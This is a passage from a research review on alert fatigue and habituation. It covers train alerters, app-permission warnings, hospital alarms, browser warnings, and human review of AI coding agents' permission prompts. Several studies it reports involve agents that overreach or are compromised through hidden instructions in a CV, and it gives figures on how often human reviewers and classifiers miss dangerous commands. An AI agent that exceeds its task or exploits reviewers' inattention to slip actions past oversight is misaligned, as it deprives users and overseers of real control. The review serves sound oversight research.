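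Their main test was of the alerter, the American version of the vigilance device. If an engineer hasn't touched the controls for a set time, a silent countdown appears on the screen. An alarm sounds after five seconds, and if the engineer still does nothing, the train brakes. The researchers expected engineers to respond more and more slowly as the alerter repeated. They also played an unfamiliar tone from time to time, expecting it to restore the engineers' attention and speed up their next response.

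Engineers took an average of 3.75 seconds to answer the first alerter after an unfamiliar tone and 3.52 seconds to answer the last one before the next tone. The difference was not statistically significant, and habituation would have made the later responses slower, not faster. Five of the eight engineers got faster between tones and three got slower. None of them ever let the alerter stop the train.

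Eight people may have been too few to reveal a modest change, especially since some engineers were consistently faster than others. Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) also had a small sample in *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, which tested 14 professional drivers in a German simulator. After a long, mentally tiring task, the drivers missed more reminders to operate the dead man's handle. The effect was large by the usual conventions, but with so few drivers it fell well short of statistical significance.

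The American engineers also had little time to habituate during the experiment. Each answered an average of 36 alerters by pressing the button. The experimenter's laptop played a tone as a reminder to speak as the train dispatcher, and the radio unintentionally carried it to the engineers. They heard 10 to 13 of these unfamiliar tones per session, which interrupted the sequence of alerters and may have kept their attention from fading. The route was new to them, some of the rules differed from their usual ones, and strangers were watching. Two engineers said they felt more attentive than on an ordinary day.

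A larger problem is that slower answers may be the wrong sign of habituation to look for. Ozdemir and colleagues counted slowing as habituation, whereas the Batman experiment counted faster dismissal. Both can make sense, because people who habituate may answer an optional alarm more slowly but a compulsory one faster, as their response becomes automatic. The drowsy subjects in the German chamber would have passed a test of response speed. Timing is also a problem. If Ozdemir and colleagues started the clock when the countdown appeared, as their description suggests, then the average answer came before the alarm made any sound, and their study provides little evidence about habituation to sounds.

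Even so, habituation may be weaker in skilled operators. These engineers had an average of 17.5 years' experience, and they knew that ignoring the alerter would stop the train. The Brigham Young participants, by contrast, lost nothing by letting their attention drift. The simulator study can't confirm this explanation, because it included no novices, and years of experience made no apparent difference among the eight engineers. Their attention to the alerter may also have reached its lowest level years earlier. But if so, an unfamiliar tone should have revived it at least briefly, and the response times show no sign of that, which is the strongest reason to take the null result seriously.

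The researchers had asked the engineers to press a separate button whenever they heard a tone. The engineers missed 9 of the 68 tones that the researchers played on purpose, often while they were busy with something else, such as sounding the horn. These misses may reflect workload more than habit, but they occurred in people who never failed to satisfy the alerter. The study is good evidence that experienced engineers don't quickly become slow to answer, but it doesn't show how much they take in when they answer.

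### Short exposure and low stakes

Laboratories are the best place to find out why people's responses to repeated warnings change and how quickly. An experimenter can decide when each warning appears, record where a person looks in the following second, and introduce an unfamiliar stimulus to test whether tiredness explains the change. A software company would struggle to do any of this with its own logs, because its users see different requests at different times and get tired as the day goes on.

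It is much harder to make a laboratory warning matter to participants. The Batman researchers tried by telling them that the websites were real and that they visited them at their own risk. Many believed it, and one wrote afterwards that he had panicked for a second. But a scare during a five-minute task is very different from being responsible for a company's customer records. Engineers in a train simulator also know that they can't kill anyone. Low stakes might make people more careless than they would be at work, while the presence of researchers might make them more careful, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

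The other weakness is how closely the experiments spaced warnings and how briefly they ran. In the scanner, people saw 160 warnings a day for five days. In the group's later app-store experiment, they saw fewer than five a day, which is closer to ordinary life. Showing warnings close together probably exaggerates how fast attention fades. It may also hide slower changes, since Wagner's theory predicts that habituation lasts longer when stimuli are widely spaced. Nobody in these experiments faced the same prompt for months, as a programmer or a train driver does.

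Ozdemir and colleagues recommend filming experienced engineers on their regular routes and timing their responses before and after an unfamiliar tone. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has sponsored tests, in the same simulator, of systems that monitor engineers for conditions such as fatigue and inattention. A camera or sensor of that kind could help with the problem the German researchers found, because it can keep checking the engineer between button presses.

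## Field experiments on whether decisions get worse

Fading attention doesn't prove that decisions get worse, because a reviewer who only glances at a prompt might still refuse the right requests. To measure how often reviewers catch bad requests, experimenters plant known bad ones among ordinary ones, and they must make sure that a wrong answer does no damage. Researchers at Brigham Young University set up an app store and checked the security of its apps themselves. Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt, so the dangerous command it displayed never ran.

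Experimenters have to choose how many bad requests to plant. The Brigham Young students each saw about 26, so the researchers could follow the same people's decisions for weeks. But 37% of the students' requests were bad, which gave them good reason to keep checking. Anthropic planted one bad command per person, which is closer to ordinary work, but one decision per person isn't enough to show whether anyone's judgement got worse.

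### Three weeks in an app store

The app-store study is the second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance and colleagues. Each weekday for three weeks, students picked three little-known Android apps from a list of ten, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app would receive. Most of the possible permissions were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were forbidden: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data.

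The students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions before starting, so anyone who later accepted one was breaking a rule they knew. To make the danger believable, the researchers falsely told them that the store had no connection with the research team, which couldn't vouch for its apps. Students earned course credit and up to $40, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they might lose the credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

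Of the 134 students who began, 32 dropped out in the first week. The other 102 saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 were for risky apps that asked for a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, and for the other 47 it was polymorphic, meaning its appearance changed. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students with the fixed warning refused 55% and students with the changing one refused 76%.

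This happened at fewer than five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7% if the design was fixed and 1.2% if it changed. At the students' average pace, those odds would halve in five or six weekdays with a fixed warning and about twelve with a changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, as habituation theory predicts, but this result came from a one-sided test and would narrowly miss significance in the more usual two-sided test.

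The decline could have causes other than habituation. No risky app harmed any student, so some may have stopped believing the warnings. Refusing an app also took effort. The student still needed three apps to rank, and each app she selected after the first three had a 50% chance of listing a forbidden permission, so replacing one refused app would take two more attempts on average.

Both groups had the same experience of harmless apps and the same extra work, so neither explains the 21-point gap between them, which is good evidence that habituation affects decisions. The 11-point decline among students with changing warnings could come from habituation, the experience of harmless apps, or the extra work. The students probably hadn't forgotten which permissions were dangerous, because in a final survey they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with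 2 for the harmless ones.

Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky warnings, so the experiment gives no false refusal rate. If a flipping or jiggling warning put some students off installing anything at all, part of its advantage did not come from better judgement.

### One dangerous command per tester

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted partway through their coding sessions. They should have been able to read the commands, since Anthropic calls them developers in a chart described on Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

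Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester got only one planted command, so the early and late answers came from different people. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented in the late group. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group. Random timing would reduce the problem but not remove it, because only testers whose sessions reached 50 prompts could give a late answer. Planting several commands at random points in each session would allow a comparison within the same person, although a tester who spotted one might be on guard for the next.

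Even if the whole decline is real, repetition during the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the early commands. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work. Others may not have cared much, because they had no code or customer data of their own to lose. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful, but if they assumed it was testing their coding, studying prompts may have seemed like a waste of time. A programmer protecting her own company's database might well do better than 13.6%.

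The low starting point also matters for models of tired reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she reviewed 64% of the actions under the safest policy, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When she had to review everything, 57% got through. Turan stressed that this result followed from an assumed curve and called for a study of real reviewers. Two months later, Anthropic's testers started at 17%, below the floor in Turan's model. Fewer prompts could help people like them only modestly unless something else changed too.

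The experiment has no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in everyday work. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by (1 − 0.136) / (1 − 0.03), or about 0.89. For testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, the ratio would be about 0.98, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from their approval.

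### What people caught and the classifier missed

A reviewer with a low catch rate could still be useful if she caught the commands that software missed. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
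|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, a result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the cases were independent. People and software apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming or because the danger lay outside their text. But if many testers saw the same commands, all 116 misses could come from just a handful, and the overlap might be different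 with another set.

These testers answered every prompt. Someone who saw only the requests a classifier had flagged as suspicious might check them more carefully, because there would be fewer to read and a larger share would be bad.

### Short sessions with many bad requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* includes a small test of that arrangement, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

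The 34 participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, and only about 6% of the necessary ones. For another 44 participants, a language model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of overreaching actions among their prompts from 39% to 70%, yet they refused only 53.9% of those actions.

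Removing harmless prompts, the remedy with the broadest theoretical support, therefore brought no improvement here. This result is weak evidence against the remedy, because nobody saw more than 18 prompts and the base rate was high from the start, so there was little habituation to undo. The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules beforehand and then received about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among participants who decided every request themselves. This shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee closer scrutiny, but the experiment can't show why these participants approved more, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

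Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group's catch rate rises to about 68%.

People can also approve a bad request because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays. The first was a conventional prompt that briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in a sentence, for instance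 that the file about to go to an auditor contained raw invoice data. The final column below shows how much an approval multiplies the odds that a request is malicious, calculated from the two error rates.

| Display | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median time | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 0.60 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 0.48 |
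| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 0.37 |
| Stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 0.28 |

Someone who spends 16 seconds on a prompt is probably not clicking by reflex, yet people with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the malicious requests. Most of the improvement came from supplying more information. The added benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the interval around the 8-point difference from the log includes zero. The statement also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people with either display approved 7 of 30.

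In both of these experiments, participants only had to judge requests. They saw at most 18, and at least 39% were bad. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task, and each saw one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which would help explain the testers' lower catch rate. But the studies differ in too many other ways, including the kind of request and the people recruited, to show how much rarity contributed. An experiment that changed only the share of bad requests could measure this.

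*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision without renewal prompts. Participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, and letting the agent's playback continue counted as approval. Doing nothing therefore let the agent continue, which is the reverse of a fail-closed default. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

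### Misplaced confidence and the effect of feedback

People who miss a problem often feel sure they checked properly. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that an attacker had compromised, for example by hiding instructions in a job applicant's CV. Beforehand, 76% said they often double-checked AI output. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 8.6% of those who had seen a single disclaimer at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20% for people who saw a constant reminder and 25% for people whose work stopped for an alert when the agent's output was suspicious.

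Interruption may therefore help, although three-quarters of the people who got the alerts still reported nothing odd. The differences between the groups are hard to assess because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each but list groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results table. The study also measured what people noticed, which may differ from what they would have refused.

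In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in finished work instead of in permission prompts. Their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one solution was correct, one failed its automated checks with a comment explaining the fault, and one contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round. After the researchers showed them their results, participants fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

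Repeated review doesn't always make people worse, at least when they learn what they missed. But because every participant received feedback, practice may account for some of the gain. In both rounds, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code met the requirements. They rated that confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden defect remained.

The two studies had opposite results on expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Li and colleagues report that technical experts noticed fewer attacks than other people, 6.8% compared with 9.6% among those who saw only the disclaimer. That is about 5 of 69 experts and 11 of 114 others, so the difference could easily be chance.

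A visible failure may also make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after the task that failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but it should be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on an occasional planted failure to keep reviewers alert.

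## Hospital records of alarms and prescribing alerts

The longest of these experiments on repeated warnings ran for three weeks. Hospital records cover months and years of ordinary work, during which nurses and doctors respond to thousands of warnings and a wrong response can kill a patient.

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm to call a nurse, and if nobody comes, the patient's treatment continues. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor with an alert, and the doctor must either change the order or override the alert by dismissing it. An alert therefore works much like a permission prompt, because the doctor can't continue without answering. Inattention to alarms should appear in the records as slow or missing responses, and inattention to alerts as a high rate of overrides.

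### How many alarms are false

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

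Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing one's teeth, for instance, can disturb the electrical signal enough to look like a lethal rhythm. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms, so the overall figure is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

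The share also varied a great deal by type of alarm. It was 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm, and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It would therefore be sensible for a nurse to respond faster to a fibrillation alarm than to a bradycardia alarm.

Even a true alarm may need no action. One patient had 334 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but an implanted device ended each episode. Guidelines call for drug treatment when the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds. Of the monitors' other 3,527 alarms for this rhythm, only 12, or about 1 in 300, were true and lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening.

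### Nurses on video

Staff have alarm fatigue when they respond more slowly, or not at all, because they are exposed to many alarms, most of which need no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for it by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, 2015). When an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward.

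Nurses responded more slowly to patients whose monitors had recently given many alarms that needed no action. The table gives response times from the researchers' statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

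The lowest group differed significantly from the other two in statistical tests, but the two higher groups did not differ significantly from each other. On the ward, a minority of very long waits accounted for much of the slowing. After 80 or more unneeded alarms, nurses responded to half of new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than in the lowest group, but they took nearly an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of them.

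This could mean that nurses were tuning alarms out, but it could also mean that they had good reason to think the alarms were false. A nurse who has checked on a wriggling baby five times in a morning has good evidence that the sixth alarm is false too. The study also included too few nurses to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was.

The same group later ran a larger study that did adjust for such differences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), it covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time, the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

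Nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond to an alarm, but only 1.2 minutes if it signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They took 11.7 minutes if a relative was in the room with the child and 6.3 if not. They were also about twice as fast if an earlier alarm from the same child had needed intervention. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. That average comes from 50 alarms at most, and staffing may explain part of it, since nurses with a single patient were much faster than those with more than two. Still, a nurse who had stopped noticing alarms would be slow to respond to all of them. The researchers think nurses judge from experience how likely each alarm is to be serious.

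One result does fit habituation that builds over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become numb to alarms, or they may have learned which ones can wait. Comparing the two groups' responses to actionable alarms alone could show which explanation is right, but the data include only 50 such alarms, which is too few.

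### Reports of deaths

People usually take alarm fatigue seriously because of fatal cases. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes one in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). A 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury. His rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen set off alarms, but staff did not respond for an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He died several days later.

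The Joint Commission's database held 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. The Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives counts only for other factors. In 36 events someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, in 25 staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere, and in 21 the settings were wrong. An event could involve more than one of these factors. Constant false alarms may well have led staff to turn some of the alarms off. But staff can't habituate to an alarm they never hear, so preventing at least some of the deaths blamed on unanswered alarms requires a different remedy.

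Hospitals mostly submit such reports voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that they represent a small proportion of events and can't show how common these are or whether they are increasing. A hospital that files many reports may have more accidents or staff who are more willing to report them. The totals also depend on which reports are counted. The Joint Commission cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported to a US Food and Drug Administration database between January 2005 and June 2010. For the same period, ECRI (2013), a nonprofit that studies medical safety, gives 216 reports from manufacturers. The database also accepts reports from hospitals, which may account for some of the gap.

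The reports are still good evidence that staff can leave a genuine alarm unanswered until it is too late, and hospitals can learn from them which failures to look for.

### When an override is the right answer

Prescribing alerts leave a more complete record, because the software logs every answer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Some of these overrides may have been considered decisions rather than rubber-stamping, because an alert can be wrong. For example, a doctor may override an allergy warning because she knows that the patient has taken the drug safely for years.

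Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of more than 157,000 alerts shown to 1,718 outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. The clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate. The alerts they were most likely to override included suggestions to substitute a drug from an approved list, which often have more to do with cost than safety.

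Out of every 100 alerts, then, clinicians overrode about 28 correctly and 24 wrongly, and accepted 48. If all 48 accepted alerts concerned orders that needed changing, clinicians caught 48 of 72 bad orders, or about two-thirds. The true catch rate can't be higher than that, and may have been lower, because clinicians may have changed some orders that were fine. Neither the override rate nor the approval rate for permission prompts is enough on its own to calculate a catch rate.

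However, clinicians can override an alert appropriately, or accept one, without thinking about it. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians 0.2%. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow the software's advice more readily because they have less training in pharmacology.

### Two studies of repetition

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) directly tested whether people respond less as they see more alerts. It followed 178 physicians whose software alerted them to an ongoing clinical trial that needed participants. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that the physicians initially responded to about half of the alerts. The response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and was 35% in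 week 36.

Ancker and colleagues describe this as a fall of 2.7% a week, but that would have reduced a 50% response rate to about 19% by the end. A fall of 2.7% every two weeks would have reduced it to about 31%, which is much closer to what happened.

A gradual decline that levels off looks like habituation, but anything else that changed during the 36 weeks could have contributed. Embi and Leonard randomly assigned physicians to receive the alerts, but they measured the decline by following those physicians over time. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early on, for example, or learned that few of their patients qualified. The alerts were also meant to help with research, and ignoring them put nobody in danger.

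Ancker and colleagues used a much larger set of records and reached a different conclusion. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Most of the evidence comes from the reminders because clinicians accepted so few drug warnings that the rate could hardly fall further.

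Each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, which would take a rate of 20% down to 14%. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

These results compare clinicians with one another, so they don't show that anyone's responses got worse as reminders accumulated. Clinicians who received many reminders per visit may have had more complicated patients, for whom a standard recommendation was more often unsuitable. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the average number of illnesses among each clinician's patients, but that is a rough measure of complexity.

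The researchers tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders over time. If clinicians had become numb to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked soon after its introduction and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. The researchers concluded that their data did not support desensitization, their term for declining responses to an alert that people see repeatedly.

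This is weaker evidence against habituation than it seems, because the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. The experiment with the Batman pictures suggested that habituation spreads to similar prompts, so clinicians might have paid little attention to a new reminder from its first day. Acceptance would then have stayed flat, as it mostly did. Monthly averages could also hide a rapid fall in acceptance over the first dozen showings. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' heavy exposure to alerts may have hidden some effects.

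Their figures on repeated drug warnings are the most relevant to renewed authorization, because the same clinician saw a warning about the same patient again. Clinicians who had overridden the first warning overrode later ones 99.9% of the time. Reflexive overrides would produce that rate, but so would sound decisions about patients whose condition hadn't changed. Either way, an auditor who knew that a clinician had overridden the first warning would learn almost nothing from the later responses.

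### Habituation, overload or bad alerts

The main alternative explanation to habituation in this research is overload, meaning that people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort through. Habituation should make a clinician respond less to an alert she has seen many times, even if it appears alone, whereas overload should make her miss an important alert that arrives with five others, even if it is new to her.

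Two studies that Ancker and colleagues cite support overload as the explanation. In one, experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction warnings. The only factor they found associated with these mistakes was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. This is better evidence than an override rate because it concerns only overrides that were wrong. The other was a randomized trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. But a systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, and a later study also found none.

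A third possibility is that the alerts are irrelevant or arrive when the clinician is doing something else. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 Australian hospital doctors, who said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment. One had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose and got a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. The New York reminders also usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, so clinicians may have overridden some of them because they were busy with something else. Showing such an alert at a better time might help more than redesigning it.

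Some of the Australian doctors said that useless alerts did not fatigue them because they no longer relied on the alerts. This is a problem for research that measures fatigue by asking people about it. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026), a survey of nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care, used only questionnaires and had no data on how many alarms the nurses heard or how they responded. If nurses answered as those doctors did, they could report very little fatigue even on a ward where everyone had stopped relying on the alarms.

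The hospital evidence supports overload and poor alerts as explanations more than it supports habituation, although the only test of new reminders was poorly suited to detecting habituation. The explanations also overlap, because an irrelevant alert both clutters the screen and gives the clinician another reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant.

### Removing and ranking alerts

One paediatric hospital tried to improve responses to alerts by removing irrelevant ones, and Ancker and colleagues report that its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But the rate could have fallen that far without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. Suppose they see 1,000 alerts, override 930 and accept 70. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%, and accept the same 70. This would spare the pharmacists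 500 interruptions, but the hospital would have to count wrong overrides before and after the change to know whether their judgement improved.

Programmes to reduce bedside alarms have had modest results. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016), an intensive care unit changed its monitors' default settings and gave nurses a standard training session. Logged alarms fell by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. The researchers didn't check whether patients were equally ill before and after the changes, and they judged the changes insufficient to make the alarm system safer.

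*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) tested written guidance for intensive care nurses. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. A response counted as effective only if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or informed a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective. The study therefore measured how thoroughly nurses checked alarms, but not how many patients in danger they would otherwise have missed.

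A short delay before the alarm sounds might remove far more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced all of those, but it would also have delayed the alarm for a baby whose oxygen level was still falling. Hospitals therefore have to base the delay on how quickly each condition becomes dangerous.

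New monitoring equipment can add alarms faster than such programmes remove them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies on the effects of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, 14 found positive effects, and four found a mixture. In some cases, staff who were exhausted by earlier experience with alarms had deliberately disabled them.

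For prescribing alerts, hospitals can also rank warnings by severity, so that only the most serious interrupt the doctor. The highest tier may be a hard stop, which blocks an order and which the doctor can't dismiss with a click. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown it is feasible to rank alerts, to require a written reason for overriding a serious one, and to use software that learns from each prescriber's responses which alerts to suppress.

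In the Boston study, nearly half of the overrides were inappropriate. Software that learned from them which alerts to suppress would hide some that doctors had been wrong to dismiss, just as a permission system can treat habitual approval as a sign of trust. To avoid this, hospitals would need to train the software on overrides that an expert had reviewed.

Evidence about patient harm has advanced much less than these techniques. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) still estimates harm from the Joint Commission's 98 events and the 566 deaths reported to the Food and Drug Administration. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes individual incidents, including one in which a patient died of breathing problems after staff turned off the alarms and did not turn them back on.

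Serious events are too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own death rate. In one month, only six patients in the five San Francisco units had ventricular tachycardia that lasted 30 seconds or more, and three of them had asked not to be resuscitated. A hospital that halved its alarms could wait years for a measurable change in deaths. If someone reviewed the recordings to decide which alarms were actionable, the hospital could find out much sooner whether nurses were reaching those patients faster.

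## What usage records show about software prompts and AI agents

Software companies can record far more responses to prompts than a hospital can. In May and June 2013, Google and Mozilla recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in their browsers, Chrome and Firefox. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed these records and found that people heeded most warnings in five of the six types they studied, although many security experts had believed that users ignored them.

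### Why people heeded some browser warnings

Each warning filled the page, and people could leave or click through to the site. Malware warnings appeared for sites that infect computers, phishing warnings for sites that trick people into revealing passwords, and certificate warnings for sites that couldn't prove their identity. The table shows how often people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
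|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Logs seldom show whether a user's answer was right, but malware and phishing warnings are a partial exception. Both browsers relied on a Google list of dangerous sites that contained very few mistakes, so almost everyone who clicked through took a real risk. The share of users who left, which ranged from 77% to 93%, is therefore close to the share of real threats that users avoided. By comparison, Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The browser users had their own computers to protect, and the warnings they saw were nearly always correct.

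Certificate warnings were much less reliable. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning because they were misconfigured. Clicking through could therefore be the right decision, and people clicked through more often, as the theory of false alarms predicts.

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and false alarms alone don't explain the difference. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one, but the extra effort probably mattered little, since 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users had no optional warning to heed there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

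By default, Firefox also remembered a user's decision permanently, while Chrome soon asked again. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one departure and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record nine click-throughs and a rate of 90% for the same behavior.

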